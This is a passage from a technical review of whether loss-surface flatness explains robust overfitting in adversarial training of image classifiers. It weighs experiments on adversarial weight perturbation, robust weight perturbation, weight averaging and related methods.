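*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* derives a bound that changes over time. The random choice of training batches makes the weights fluctuate, and the paper treats these fluctuations as the posterior. The important term is ½ Σ λᵢσᵢ², where λᵢ is the curvature in direction i and σᵢ² is the variance of the weights in that direction. When the learning rate falls tenfold at epoch 100, the fluctuations shrink and so does this term, which fits the jump in test robustness. Between epochs 100 and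 150, the leading curvatures rise about fourfold and the variance of the gradient noise about twofold, and the term grows again as test robustness declines.

This is the closest the theory comes to explaining the timing of robust overfitting, but it is a diagnosis rather than a proof. The paper tracks at most 20 directions out of millions and omits several terms from its estimates, so the curves show a trend but not the value of the bound. It also computes the Hessian with the adversarial examples held fixed, which misses part of the curvature.

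The role of curvature in the explanation is less clear than it seems, too. Once the fluctuations have settled, the paper's formula for each direction is

λσ² = αv / ( (1 − μ)(2 − αλ/(1 + μ)) ),

where α is the learning rate, v is the variance of the gradient noise and μ is the momentum, which carries over part of each update to the next. A sharper direction also confines the weights more tightly, so most of the effect of λ cancels. With α = 0.01 and μ = 0.9, training is stable for curvatures up to 380. A rise in λ from 25 to 100 increases the term by only 27%, while doubling v doubles it. Unless the curvature is close to the stability limit, the growth in this term comes mainly from noisier gradients and not from a sharper loss.

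## Measurements of flatness across models and during training

The theory leaves open whether sharpness and robust overfitting occur together. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues judged flatness by eye from plots of the loss. Stutz and colleagues measured it numerically in more than 70 networks. Both groups found a sharper adversarial loss where robust generalisation was worse. The relationship is strong, but much of it may reflect how closely each network fits its training data.

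### Flatness during a training run

Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, and plotted the adversarial loss around the weights every 20 epochs. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103. Until then, the robust generalisation gap was small and the loss surface was flat. The surface then sharpened steadily as the gap widened, reaching 41 points by the end of training (84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images).

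The same pattern appeared with two other architectures, on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, under an ℓ2 budget, and with cosine and cyclic learning-rate schedules. SVHN is the most informative case because it shows that sharpening is not just a side effect of an abrupt cut in the learning rate. Robustness on SVHN peaked and the surface began to sharpen at around epoch 10, long before the first cut.

The learning rate still seems to matter, because the two runs began to overfit at very different times but at similar learning rates. The gap opened after about epoch 120 with the cosine schedule and epoch 175 with the cyclic one, where the schedules' formulas give learning rates of about 0.035 and 0.042. (The paper gives 0.34 and 0.16, but the cosine schedule never reaches 0.34.) A low rate lets a network fit individual training images more precisely, which could both widen the gap and sharpen the loss surface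 without either causing the other.

Some sharpening is also expected because Wu and colleagues plotted the loss on training images, and this loss is very low late in training. In the plain AT run by Stutz and colleagues, the final adversarial loss was 0.17 on training images and 3.91 on test images. A weight perturbation that partly undoes such a close fit will raise the training loss a lot, but it will have a smaller effect on a network that never fitted the images closely.

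Stutz and colleagues largely avoided this problem by measuring flatness on test images. They trained a ResNet-18 for 150 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.05 and cutting it tenfold at epochs 60, 90 and 120. The best checkpoint was at epoch 60. From then on, the adversarial test loss, both flatness measures and the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose together.

Training with self-supervision or extra unlabelled images reduced both the rise in test loss and the sharpening. Label smoothing prevented most of the sharpening, but the adversarial test loss still rose.

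### Flatness across training methods

Wu and colleagues also compared plain AT with four alternatives: TRADES, early stopping, MART, which gives misclassified examples more weight, and RST, which adds unlabelled images. All four had flatter surfaces and smaller gaps than plain AT, and the methods with smaller gaps had flatter surfaces.

Early stopping had the flattest loss landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest test robustness, because it ends training while training robustness is still low. Wu and colleagues conclude that flatness improves test robustness only if training robustness is also high.

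Stutz and colleagues tested the relationship on a much larger scale. They trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, activation functions, batch sizes, learning-rate schedules, regularisers and variants of AT, usually with several settings of each. They let every run finish and saved the network every five epochs, then chose each run's best checkpoint using 500 test images that they kept out of the other measurements.

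Across these networks, adversarial test loss correlated more strongly with average-case flatness (0.85) than with worst-case flatness (0.54). Average-case flatness thus accounts for about 72% of the variation in loss, and worst-case flatness for about 29%. The weaker correlation with worst-case flatness is surprising given that Wu and colleagues emphasize the most damaging weight perturbations. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the worst-case measure is harder to compare across methods because it depends more on the size of the neighbourhood.

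The table shows some of their results. AutoAugment distorts the training images in ways chosen by an automatic search, and SiLU is a smooth alternative to the ReLU activation.

| Training method | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust training error, last (%) | Robust test error, last (%) | Robust test error, early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 43.2 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
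| AutoAugment | 0.49 | 0.69 | 47.9 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 15.8 | 56.7 | 53.4 |
| Self-supervision | 0.33 | 2.63 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 56.8 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 46.1 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 4.20 | 5.6 | 60.0 | 53.7 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 5.98 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 8.0 | 61.2 | 54.0 |
| Plain AT | 1.21 | 6.48 | 10.7 | 62.8 | 54.6 |

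The trend is clear at the extremes, but there are large exceptions. Entropy-SGD has the best average-case flatness in the table, yet its robust error at the end of training is almost ten points higher than that of the model trained with extra unlabelled images. SiLU is less flat on average than plain AT, but its robust error is 2.8 points lower. That difference could be partly chance, since an error rate near 60% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even so, SiLU's sharper average-case surface did not make it less robust.

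Weight clipping, which caps the size of every weight, is another exception. Tightening the cap from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered robust error from 59.6% to 56.5%. Average-case flatness worsened from 0.26 to 0.41, but worst-case flatness improved from 7.41 to 4.58. Stutz and colleagues conclude that a robust network needs at least some flatness, either average-case or worst-case. This version of the claim is harder to refute because a network that is sharp by one measure can still satisfy it by the other.

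Stutz and colleagues also measured eight published networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, all of which used early stopping. These networks were more robust and flatter than their own, which they take as confirmation that flatter networks are more robust. Among the eight, however, the more robust networks tend to be less flat. The most robust network, with an error of 40.8%, has the worst average-case flatness, at 0.70 (lower is flatter). The least robust, with an error of 57.6%, is the third flattest, at 0.30. The correlation between average-case flatness and adversarial test loss is about −0.84, or about −0.78 without one network that has an unusually flat surface and a high loss. Eight networks trained in different ways are too few to establish a reversed relationship, but they don't support the claim that flatter networks are more robust.

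### Best and last checkpoints

Most of the differences between methods shrink with early stopping. Excluding the network trained on extra images, robust test error across the 19 methods in the paper's main table ranges from 53.6% to 62.8% at the end of training, but only from 53.0% to 57.8% at the early-stopped checkpoint. Plain AT improves from 62.8% to 54.6%, which puts it ahead of Entropy-SGD and self-supervision.

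The paper also groups these methods by their final robust error. The least robust group has an average-case flatness of 1.21, against 0.69 for the middle group. With early stopping, though, the least robust group has a lower error than the middle group (54.4% against 56.0%).

Stutz and colleagues don't report how flatness correlates with these error rates, but their main table contains enough data to calculate it.

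| Quantity across the 19 methods | Correlation with average-case flatness |
|---|---|
| Robust test error, last checkpoint | 0.66 |
| Robust test error, early stopping | −0.02 |
| Rise in robust test error from early stopping to last | 0.77 |
| Robust training error, last checkpoint | −0.86 |

Sharper networks lost more robustness late in training, but their best checkpoints were no less robust than those of flatter networks. Flatness at the end of training is therefore related mainly to the amount of robust overfitting, and hardly at all to the robustness a method can reach with early stopping. Because flatness was measured on the final networks, these results can't show whether a flatter best checkpoint would also be more robust.

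This partly supports the flatness explanation. Stutz and colleagues found the same relationship when they measured the drop using adversarial loss. Their early-stopped networks also had lower loss and flatter surfaces than the final versions.

The full results include individual networks in which flatness and the drop come apart.

| Setting | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust test error, early stopping (%) | Robust test error, last (%) | Rise (points) |
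|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for 20% of training examples | 0.39 | 1.40 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 6.5 |
| Entropy-SGD, five inner steps | 0.46 | 1.49 | 56.6 | 61.7 | 5.1 |
| Batches of 8 images | 1.55 | 12.27 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 0.0 |

The network trained with 20% random labels ended up about three times as flat as plain AT on average, and more than four times as flat in the worst case. It still lost 6.5 points of robust accuracy, against 8.2 for plain AT. In the network trained on batches of eight, robust error under AutoAttack didn't rise at all, although both flatness measures were worse than for plain AT. (Under the weaker PGD attack, its error rose by 1.5 points.)

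These cases count against the claim that robust overfitting requires a sharp loss surface, at least as these two measures define sharpness. The random-label network is less of an exception when judged by adversarial loss. Its test loss rose only from 1.40 to 1.89, while plain AT's rose from about 1.5 to 3.91. Flatness therefore seems to track the growth in loss better than the fall in accuracy.

### What else could produce the correlation

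The 0.85 correlation is between the adversarial loss at the trained weights, ρ(θ), and the rise in that loss when the weights move, ρ(θ + ν) − ρ(θ), both measured on the same test images. The problem is that both quantities depend on the network's confidence. Subtracting ρ(θ) doesn't create the correlation by itself. If anything, it weakens the correlation, because random error that raises ρ(θ) lowers the difference.

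Label smoothing shows how large this effect can be. Compared with plain AT, it lowers the final robust error only from 62.8% to 61.2%, but it lowers both adversarial test loss (from 3.91 to 2.12) and average-case flatness (from 1.21 to 0.65) by about 46%. A difference in confidence would explain this. Across many networks, such differences would make loss and flatness strongly correlated while having little effect on accuracy.

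Stutz and colleagues found that when the adversarial loss is above about 2.3, the level of uniform guessing, lowering it has little effect on robust error on average. Below that level, lowering the loss reduces error more directly. Much of the range of loss values behind the 0.85 correlation lies above 2.3, where loss is a poor guide to how many attacks succeed.

Differences in how well the networks fit their training data are a more serious alternative explanation. Strong regularisation keeps a network from fitting every attacked training image, and this is how AutoAugment, self-supervision and extra data appear to prevent the late decline. Stutz and colleagues make this point too, and across the settings they tested, less overfitting generally went along with higher adversarial loss on the training images.

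In a rough test across the 19 methods in their main table, robust error on the training images has a correlation of −0.85 with the rise in robust test error, slightly stronger than the 0.77 for average-case flatness. Adjusting for training error reduces the correlation for flatness to about 0.15, while adjusting for flatness leaves the correlation for training error at about −0.58.

In these data, a network's flatness adds little information beyond how well it fits the attacked training images. But nineteen methods are too few to rule out a separate role for flatness, and the adjustment for training error assumes linear relationships. The adjustment would also hide a real effect of flatness if close fitting caused harm by sharpening the loss landscape.

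### Falling sharpness under full-batch gradient descent

In Feng and Paudice's experiments, sharpness fell as adversarial training continued. They trained four kinds of small network, including a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. Every update used all 1,000 images and the same step size η, and the loss was the squared difference between the network's outputs and the labels. They used FGSM attacks with ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 4/255. They got similar results with PGD, with ℓ2 budgets, on SVHN, and with 600 or 800 images.

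This setting is useful because ordinary training behaves predictably in it. In ordinary full-batch training, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability. With η = 0.005, that level is 400. On a surface with curvature λ, each gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. This factor is below −1 when λ is larger than 2/η, so each step overshoots by more than the last.

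Under adversarial training, sharpness rose at first in the same way. It then began to oscillate and drift down, ending well below 2/η. The adversarial training loss began to oscillate at the same time but kept falling overall.

Since the attack changes the training images at every step, Feng and Paudice checked whether any constantly changing loss would reduce sharpness. They trained the convolutional network with small random perturbations instead of the attack, and sharpness evolved much as in ordinary training, so change alone doesn't explain the fall in sharpness. However, random noise usually raises the loss far less than an attack does, so this control doesn't separate the direction of the perturbation from the size of its effect on the loss.

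They explain the fall with a model that has two weights, x and y, and the loss ℓ(xy). Here ℓ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out.

1. In ordinary training, every point where xy = 0 is a minimum. The weight x shrinks to zero first. The slope with respect to y is proportional to x near the minimum, so y then stops moving and stays large. The curvature at that point is y², and it ends up just below 2/η.
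2. In adversarial training, an attacker can shift x by up to c, and the loss becomes ℓ((|x| + c)|y|). Now the slope with respect to y doesn't vanish when x reaches zero, so each step keeps shrinking y until it approaches zero too.
3. The curvature that remains is (|x| + c)², which Feng and Paudice prove is at most of order η + c².

With η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, ordinary training would end at a curvature near 200, while the adversarial limit is of order 0.02. The proof covers small step sizes and a particular set of starting points, and assumes that the weights never land exactly on a kink. The surface around the minimum still includes arbitrarily sharp points, because x could be large, but gradient descent leads the weights to a flat one.

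These results seem to conflict with the sharpening reported in the other two papers, but the experiments differ in several ways. Feng and Paudice omit part of the curvature by holding the adversarial examples fixed when they compute the Hessian, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the conflict. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* also holds the examples fixed, yet it reports that the leading curvatures rose about fourfold after the first learning-rate cut. The eigenvalue that Stutz and colleagues tracked also rose during overfitting, even though they computed it on clean images.

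The learning-rate schedule is a more likely reason. Feng and Paudice keep the learning rate constant, while in the main runs of the other papers it falls tenfold at each cut, which raises the stability limit 2/η by the same factor. A run by Stutz and colleagues with a constant learning rate of 0.05 is consistent with this explanation. It ended with an average-case flatness of 0.44 and a worst-case flatness of 0.90, compared with 1.21 and 6.48 when they cut the rate. But its robust training error was also much higher, at 37.8%, so the difference could again be due to how closely the model fit the training data.

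The squared loss may matter too. It gives the network's outputs fixed targets, so increasing the scores beyond them doesn't lower the loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence on training images rises, and confidence accounts for some of the sharpness that Stutz and colleagues measure. Full-batch training also removes the random variation between batches. That variation keeps the weights fluctuating in normal training and might prevent the regular oscillations that accompany the fall in sharpness here.

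Feng and Paudice don't report test robustness for these runs, and their budgets are small enough that any late decline would probably be mild. Their results show that adversarial training doesn't always sharpen the loss, but they don't show robust overfitting while the surface flattens. None of the three papers varies the loss, the batch size and the schedule separately, so they don't show which one reverses the trend.

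### Flatness and generalisation in ordinary training

The idea that flat minima generalise better comes from ordinary training, where the evidence for it has weakened. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested it in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* using adaptive sharpness, here scaling perturbations to the size of each weight. They repeated the measurements after normalising the class scores to remove the effect of confidence. They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

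In 56 Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. In 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, the flatter networks consistently did worse on images unlike the training set.

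Their experiment on CIFAR-10 is closest to the work on robust overfitting. They trained 200 ResNet-18 networks with different learning rates and augmentations, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among networks with the same augmentation settings, sharper ones had higher test error. But across all the networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the scores. Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate. Higher rates gave flatter networks but didn't always improve generalisation.

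Andriushchenko and colleagues set a 1% limit on training error, so they compared only networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly. They found a weak overall relationship between sharpness and test error. Stutz and colleagues did not control for fit in this way, and robust training error in their main table ranges from 3.2% to 47.9%. The weak relationship would be expected if differences in fit produce much of the correlation in adversarial training, but it is only indirect evidence, because the networks had no adversarial training and the sharpness measure was different.

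The same paper offers a reason why average-case and worst-case measures can disagree, using a simple linear model in which each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two trainable weights. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness of a solution is Σ|βᵢ| and the worst-case sharpness is max |βᵢ|. The coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) give 2 for both measures, while (1, 1, 1, 1) give an average-case sharpness of 4 and a worst-case sharpness of 1. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, but the second is flatter by the worst-case measure.

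Which solution generalises better depends on the data. The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when many inputs matter equally. The correlations of 0.85 and 0.54 in adversarial training may therefore partly reflect the dataset, and may not hold on others.

Researchers still disagree about whether a better definition would restore the link. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues instead that sharpness depends on the complexity of the function a network has to learn. It compares ordinary training with training that adds weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which perturbs the weights during training much as AWP does, but without attacking the images.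 Using measures unaffected by rescaling, it finds that the benefits of these methods often come with greater sharpness, even for SAM, which was designed to reduce it. It also finds that sharpness can't be compared meaningfully across architectures or tasks. The RobustBench networks don't all share an architecture, so they are weak evidence for either side.

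## Experiments that flatten the loss in weight space

The correlations don't show whether a sharp loss causes robust overfitting or whether both result from fitting the training images too closely. A stronger test is to flatten the loss deliberately and check whether robust overfitting decreases. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the best-known way to do this, removes most of the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last on CIFAR-10. But AWP also makes the best checkpoint more robust, and it has effects other than flattening the loss.

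### How AWP works

Plain AT minimises the adversarial loss ρ(θ) at the current weights. AWP minimises the highest adversarial loss in a small region around them:

min over θ of max { ρ(θ + ν) : ‖ν⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ γ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ for every layer l }.

The constant γ plays the same role as ξ in worst-case flatness, so the inner maximum equals ρ(θ) plus that flatness on the training images. Training can lower this maximum by fitting the images better or by finding a flatter region. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* describes a four-step procedure for each batch.

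1. Run ten steps of PGD on the images to find adversarial examples for the current weights.
2. Hold those examples fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights. Move each layer in the direction that raises the loss, by at most γ times the layer's norm. The total displacement is ν.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss again, on the same adversarial examples but at the perturbed weights θ + ν.
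4. Return to θ and take the training step from there, using the gradient from step 3: θ ← θ − α∇ρ(θ + ν).

Each image has its own perturbation, but the whole batch shares a single ν.

A small example shows why AWP favours flat regions. Suppose the training loss has one minimum with a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 100, and another with a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 10. Moving the weights by 0.05 in the curved direction raises the first loss to 0.225 and the second to about 0.133. The first minimum is therefore better under plain AT, and the second is better under AWP, though it fits the training images slightly less well. A method that targets only the worst nearby loss can thus both flatten the loss and fit the data less closely.

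Wu and colleagues found that one step was enough to choose the weight perturbation ν. Five or ten steps gave almost the same robustness, and alternating several times between attacking the images and attacking the weights added little. With one step, AWP lengthens training by only about 8%.

### A smaller drop and a higher peak

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison between plain AT and AWP in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and tested it with 20-step PGD, using budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 128/255 (ℓ2). Their results were within one point of the originals.

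| Dataset and budget | AT, best (%) | AT, last (%) | AWP, best (%) | AWP, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.3 | 45.1 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.8 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.2 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.0 | 36.2 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 72.8 | 68.4 |

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, AWP improves the last checkpoint by 9.5 points. About 3.2 points come from a higher peak and the other 6.3 from a smaller drop after the peak. Only the smaller drop is a reduction in robust overfitting. It accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on both CIFAR datasets under ℓ∞, about half under ℓ2, and less than 40% on SVHN under ℓ∞.

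SVHN under the ℓ2 budget is an exception. AWP raises robust accuracy by about six points at the best checkpoint but only three at the last, so the drop between them grows from about 1.5 points to 4.4. The drop was also larger with AWP in the original experiments, at 4.8 points compared with 1.8 for plain AT. AWP can thus make a network more robust throughout training without preventing the late decline.

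The higher peak means that AWP must lead to different weights, not just slow training down. If the network only passed through the same states later, its best checkpoint would be no better than that of plain AT. The higher peak could still be partly a benefit of preventing overfitting, because in plain AT the decline starts so soon after the first learning-rate cut that the network benefits little from the lower rate.

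In a direct comparison by Wu and colleagues, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) raised the best robust accuracy from 52.8% to 55.4%. None of the weight penalties or augmentations that Rice and colleagues had tuned matched this gain.

The improvement also holds under stronger attacks, although its size changes. The next table compares the best checkpoints of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with and without AWP. "Pre-training" starts from a network trained on another dataset.

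| Training method | PGD, without AWP (%) | PGD, with AWP (%) | AutoAttack, without AWP (%) | AutoAttack, with AWP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 56.1 | 58.1 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 59.3 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| MART | 58.6 | 60.7 | 51.1 | 54.2 |
| Pre-training | 57.4 | 61.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 |
| RST | 62.6 | 63.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 |

With pre-training, AWP's gain falls from 4.0 points under PGD to 2.5 under AutoAttack, while with MART it rises from 2.1 to 3.1. The gain is smallest under both attacks for RST, which uses extra images. This fits the idea that more data and AWP address some of the same problem, but these figures don't show whether that problem is sharpness.

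### Equal flatness without equal robustness

Wu and colleagues got clear improvements with both plain AT and TRADES when the perturbation size γ was between 0.001 and 0.005. As γ increased, the loss surface became flatter and the robust generalisation gap smaller. At γ = 0.02, where the surface was flattest and the gap smallest, both training and test robustness had fallen. Flattening beyond a certain point therefore reduces the gap by making the network fit the training data badly.

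The comparison with random perturbations is more informative because it includes two ways of reaching similar flatness. Wu and colleagues drew ν at random instead of choosing it to raise the loss. Random perturbations flattened the loss surface only when they were at least 60% as large as the weights. At 100%, the surface looked about as flat as the one AWP produced with perturbations of 0.5%. AWP improved test robustness, but the random perturbations reduced it because the network could no longer fit the attacked training images. Below 30%, random perturbations changed neither the surface nor the robustness.

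A network can therefore look flat in these plots without being robust. This supports Wu and colleagues' condition that flatness helps only if training robustness is high. It doesn't refute the claim that sharpness causes robust overfitting, because the random perturbations flattened the surface and the method failed due to poor training robustness. The plots also follow random directions, so two networks that look alike in them may differ along the directions that raise the loss most.

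Random perturbations may need different settings from adversarial ones. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) studies both outside adversarial training. It finds that training a network with more noise than it will later face makes it tolerate noise better. Adversarial weight perturbations worked well for small amounts of noise, but the gradients vanished at larger amounts. In adversarial training, Wu and colleagues tried random perturbations up to twice the size of the weights and found no useful setting, so too little noise is unlikely to explain why random perturbations did poorly.

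### Which training examples matter

Yu and colleagues (2022) accept that AWP suppresses robust overfitting but question whether flatness is the reason. They offer two experiments.

In one experiment, researchers varied the size of the weight perturbation from zero to eight times its usual value. Small perturbations improved the best checkpoint, and large ones made it much worse. They conclude that resistance to weight perturbations and resistance to attacks on images compete for the network's limited capacity, and that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) helps mainly by suppressing overfitting.

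This is evidence against the idea that a flatter network is always more robust. It is weaker evidence against sharpness as a cause of the late drop, because large perturbations also stop the network from fitting its training data. A network that never reaches high training robustness has little robustness to lose later. The SVHN results show that the conclusion that AWP mainly suppresses overfitting also depends on the dataset.

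The other experiment used the same method but changed which training images determined the weight perturbation ν. Yu and colleagues grouped the adversarial examples in each batch by loss and computed ν from one group at a time. Robust overfitting disappeared when they used only the examples with small losses, but it remained when they used only those with large losses, and robustness was also lower.

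They take this to mean that robust overfitting comes from memorising examples that are easy to learn. They think AWP works because it keeps the network from fitting these examples too closely, and that the perturbations for harder examples are a harmful side effect. The experiment does show that perturbing the weights is not enough by itself, because both versions perturb them and only one prevents the decline.

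A defender of the flatness account can reply that the sharpness may arise from small-loss examples. An example with a loss of 0.01 can get much worse when the weights move, and the number of such examples grows late in training, just as the surface sharpens. Ordinary AWP may also do little to flatten the loss on them. With cross-entropy, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to its correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. This is about 0.95 for an example with a loss of 3, but only about 0.1 for one with a loss of 0.1. A few badly classified images can therefore largely determine the direction of ν, even if the loss on well-fitted images is much sharper in some other direction. Restricting the perturbation to small-loss examples would then flatten the loss where the sharpness arises.

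The two readings imply different loss surfaces. If the network trained with large-loss perturbations is as flat as the other network and still overfits, sharpness is not the cause. If it is much sharper, the result supports the flatness account. Yu and colleagues report robustness but not flatness for these networks, so their experiment doesn't show which reading is right. Another useful control would change the loss on the same examples without perturbing the weights, as loss scaling does.

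### Robust weight perturbation

Yu and colleagues used their finding to develop robust weight perturbation (RWP), which computes the weight perturbation ν only from adversarial examples whose loss is below a threshold c. RWP updates ν up to ten times, stopping early once no example in the batch is below the threshold. Early in training, most losses are above c, so RWP behaves almost like plain AT. The weight perturbation takes effect as the network starts to fit its training images.

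Yu and colleagues set the threshold c to 1.7 for CIFAR-10, which is higher than "small loss" suggests. At that loss, the network gives the correct class a probability of 18%, compared with 10% for uniform guessing. RWP therefore perturbs the weights for many examples that the network is far from having memorised. For CIFAR-100 they set c to 4.0, or a probability of about 1.8%.

In the replication on CIFAR-10, RWP reached 58.6% at the best checkpoint and 58.0% at the last, compared with 55.5% and 54.6% for AWP. The drop between checkpoints was already small with AWP, so most of the improvement was at the best checkpoint. On CIFAR-100, the two methods were nearly equal at the best checkpoint, with 31.2% and 30.9%.

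These figures come from PGD, which increases the cross-entropy. The results are less favourable under the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which instead increases the highest wrong class score relative to the correct one.

| Training method (Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10) | 20-step PGD (%) | C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| AT with AWP | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| AT with RWP | 62.9 | 56.6 |
| TRADES | 56.1 | 53.7 |
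| TRADES with AWP | 59.2 | 55.9 |
| TRADES with RWP | 60.5 | 58.1 |

With plain AT, the advantage of RWP over AWP is 4.3 points under PGD but only 0.8 under C&W. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 made no difference to RWP, so the discrepancy comes from the loss that PGD maximizes, not the number of steps. Some of the apparent robustness probably arises because maximizing cross-entropy has become a poor way to find adversarial examples. With TRADES, the advantage is larger under C&W, which suggests that RWP can really improve robustness, but the PGD results for plain AT overstate the improvement.

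### Weight averaging

Weight averaging leaves the training steps as they are. It keeps a second set of weights θ′ and updates it after every step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

Testing uses the averaged network. With τ = 0.999, the average mainly reflects the weights from roughly the last 1,000 steps.

Averaging weights over the course of training should give a flatter solution, because training moves back and forth across a valley in the loss and the average should lie nearer the middle. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use weight averaging for this purpose, together with self-training, in which an earlier network supplies softer targets for the new one. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than with early stopping.

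Weight averaging by itself does little to prevent robust test error from rising late in training. In the networks that Stutz and colleagues measured, it reduced the rise only from 8.2 points to 7.0. It also made the final network more robust without making the loss around it flatter on average.

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) explains why weight averaging can't stop the decline in robustness. The paper tr ​ains a Wide ResNet with TRADES for 400 epochs, using batches of 512 images, so 1,000 steps take about ten epochs. Thirty epochs after the learning-rate cut, weights from before the cut make up only about 5% of the average. The averaged network then consists mostly of weights that have already overfitted, so its robustness also declines, though more slowly.

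They proposed that weight averaging helps most when robustness isn't declining, and tested this with data augmentation. Their usual augmentation pads each image and crops it at random. CutMix also replaces part of the image with a patch from another. Without weight averaging, CutMix removed the late decline, but its best checkpoint was no better than with cropping. With weight averaging, its best checkpoint was better. The figures below are for early-stopped networks on CIFAR-10, tested against a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack.

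| Augmentation | Without weight averaging (%) | With weight averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Padding and cropping | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.5 |

Weight averaging adds about five points with CutMix and less than one with cropping. This explains why Rice and colleagues, who tested augmentation without averaging, found that it couldn't beat early stopping. Combining CutMix with averaging also worked for other networks and datasets. For the largest network on CIFAR-10, with averaging used throughout, switching from cropping to CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 60.1%. On SVHN the gain was only 0.5 points, perhaps because the images often contain several digits and pasting in a patch can add another.

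The first row doesn't fit the proposed rule, because training without augmentation should overfit most, yet averaging helped more there than it did with CutMix. Preventing the decline may make averaging more useful, but something else must also affect how much it helps.

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the gains to ensembling, not flatness. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, so mistakes made by only one tend to cancel out. Ensembling two separately trained CutMix networks gave a robust accuracy of 56.4%, nearly four points higher than one alone. Three snapshots from a single CutMix run also made different mistakes, despite similar overall accuracy. Out of 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right under attack. If the network's output changes almost linearly between snapshots, averaging their weights has nearly the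 same effect as averaging their predictions.

The results for different values of τ support this explanation. With CutMix, longer averages always gave better results. With cropping, robustness peaked at τ = 0.9925, which averages over little more than one epoch, and fell with longer averages, which included more overfitted snapshots. Flatness could also explain this pattern, because averaging over a longer stretch of a stable run may give a flatter solution. Rebuffi and colleagues show that ensembling is reason enough to expect a gain, but they don't compare the flatness of the networks with and without averaging.

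An earlier version of the work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), went further by adding images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Combined with CutMix and weight averaging, these images raised robust accuracy to 64.2%. The improvement required no outside images, so extra data can provide some of its benefit without new information about the classes. This experiment, too, changed the data as well as the weights.

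Averaging also plays a part in other methods, including Moreau envelope-A, where it seems to matter more than the penalty that the theory relies on. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses it in single-step training to undo a collapse in robustness, by monitoring robustness and resetting the network towards the averaged weights when robustness falls. Pulling the weights towards the average constantly, even moderately, ruined training. The paper also finds that the training loss is nearly flat along the direction from the robust solution to the collapsed one. Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting, but this finding shows that a flat training loss doesn't guarantee robustness when the training attack is weak.

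### Sharpness-aware minimisation without adversarial examples

SAM, which perturbs only the weights, minimises the highest ordinary loss L within a radius r of the current weights. It approximates the worst perturbation with a single step:

ν = r · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖.

As in AWP, the training step uses the gradient at θ + ν. SAM does not attack the images, and it normally uses one radius for the whole network, whereas AWP sets a separate limit for each layer.

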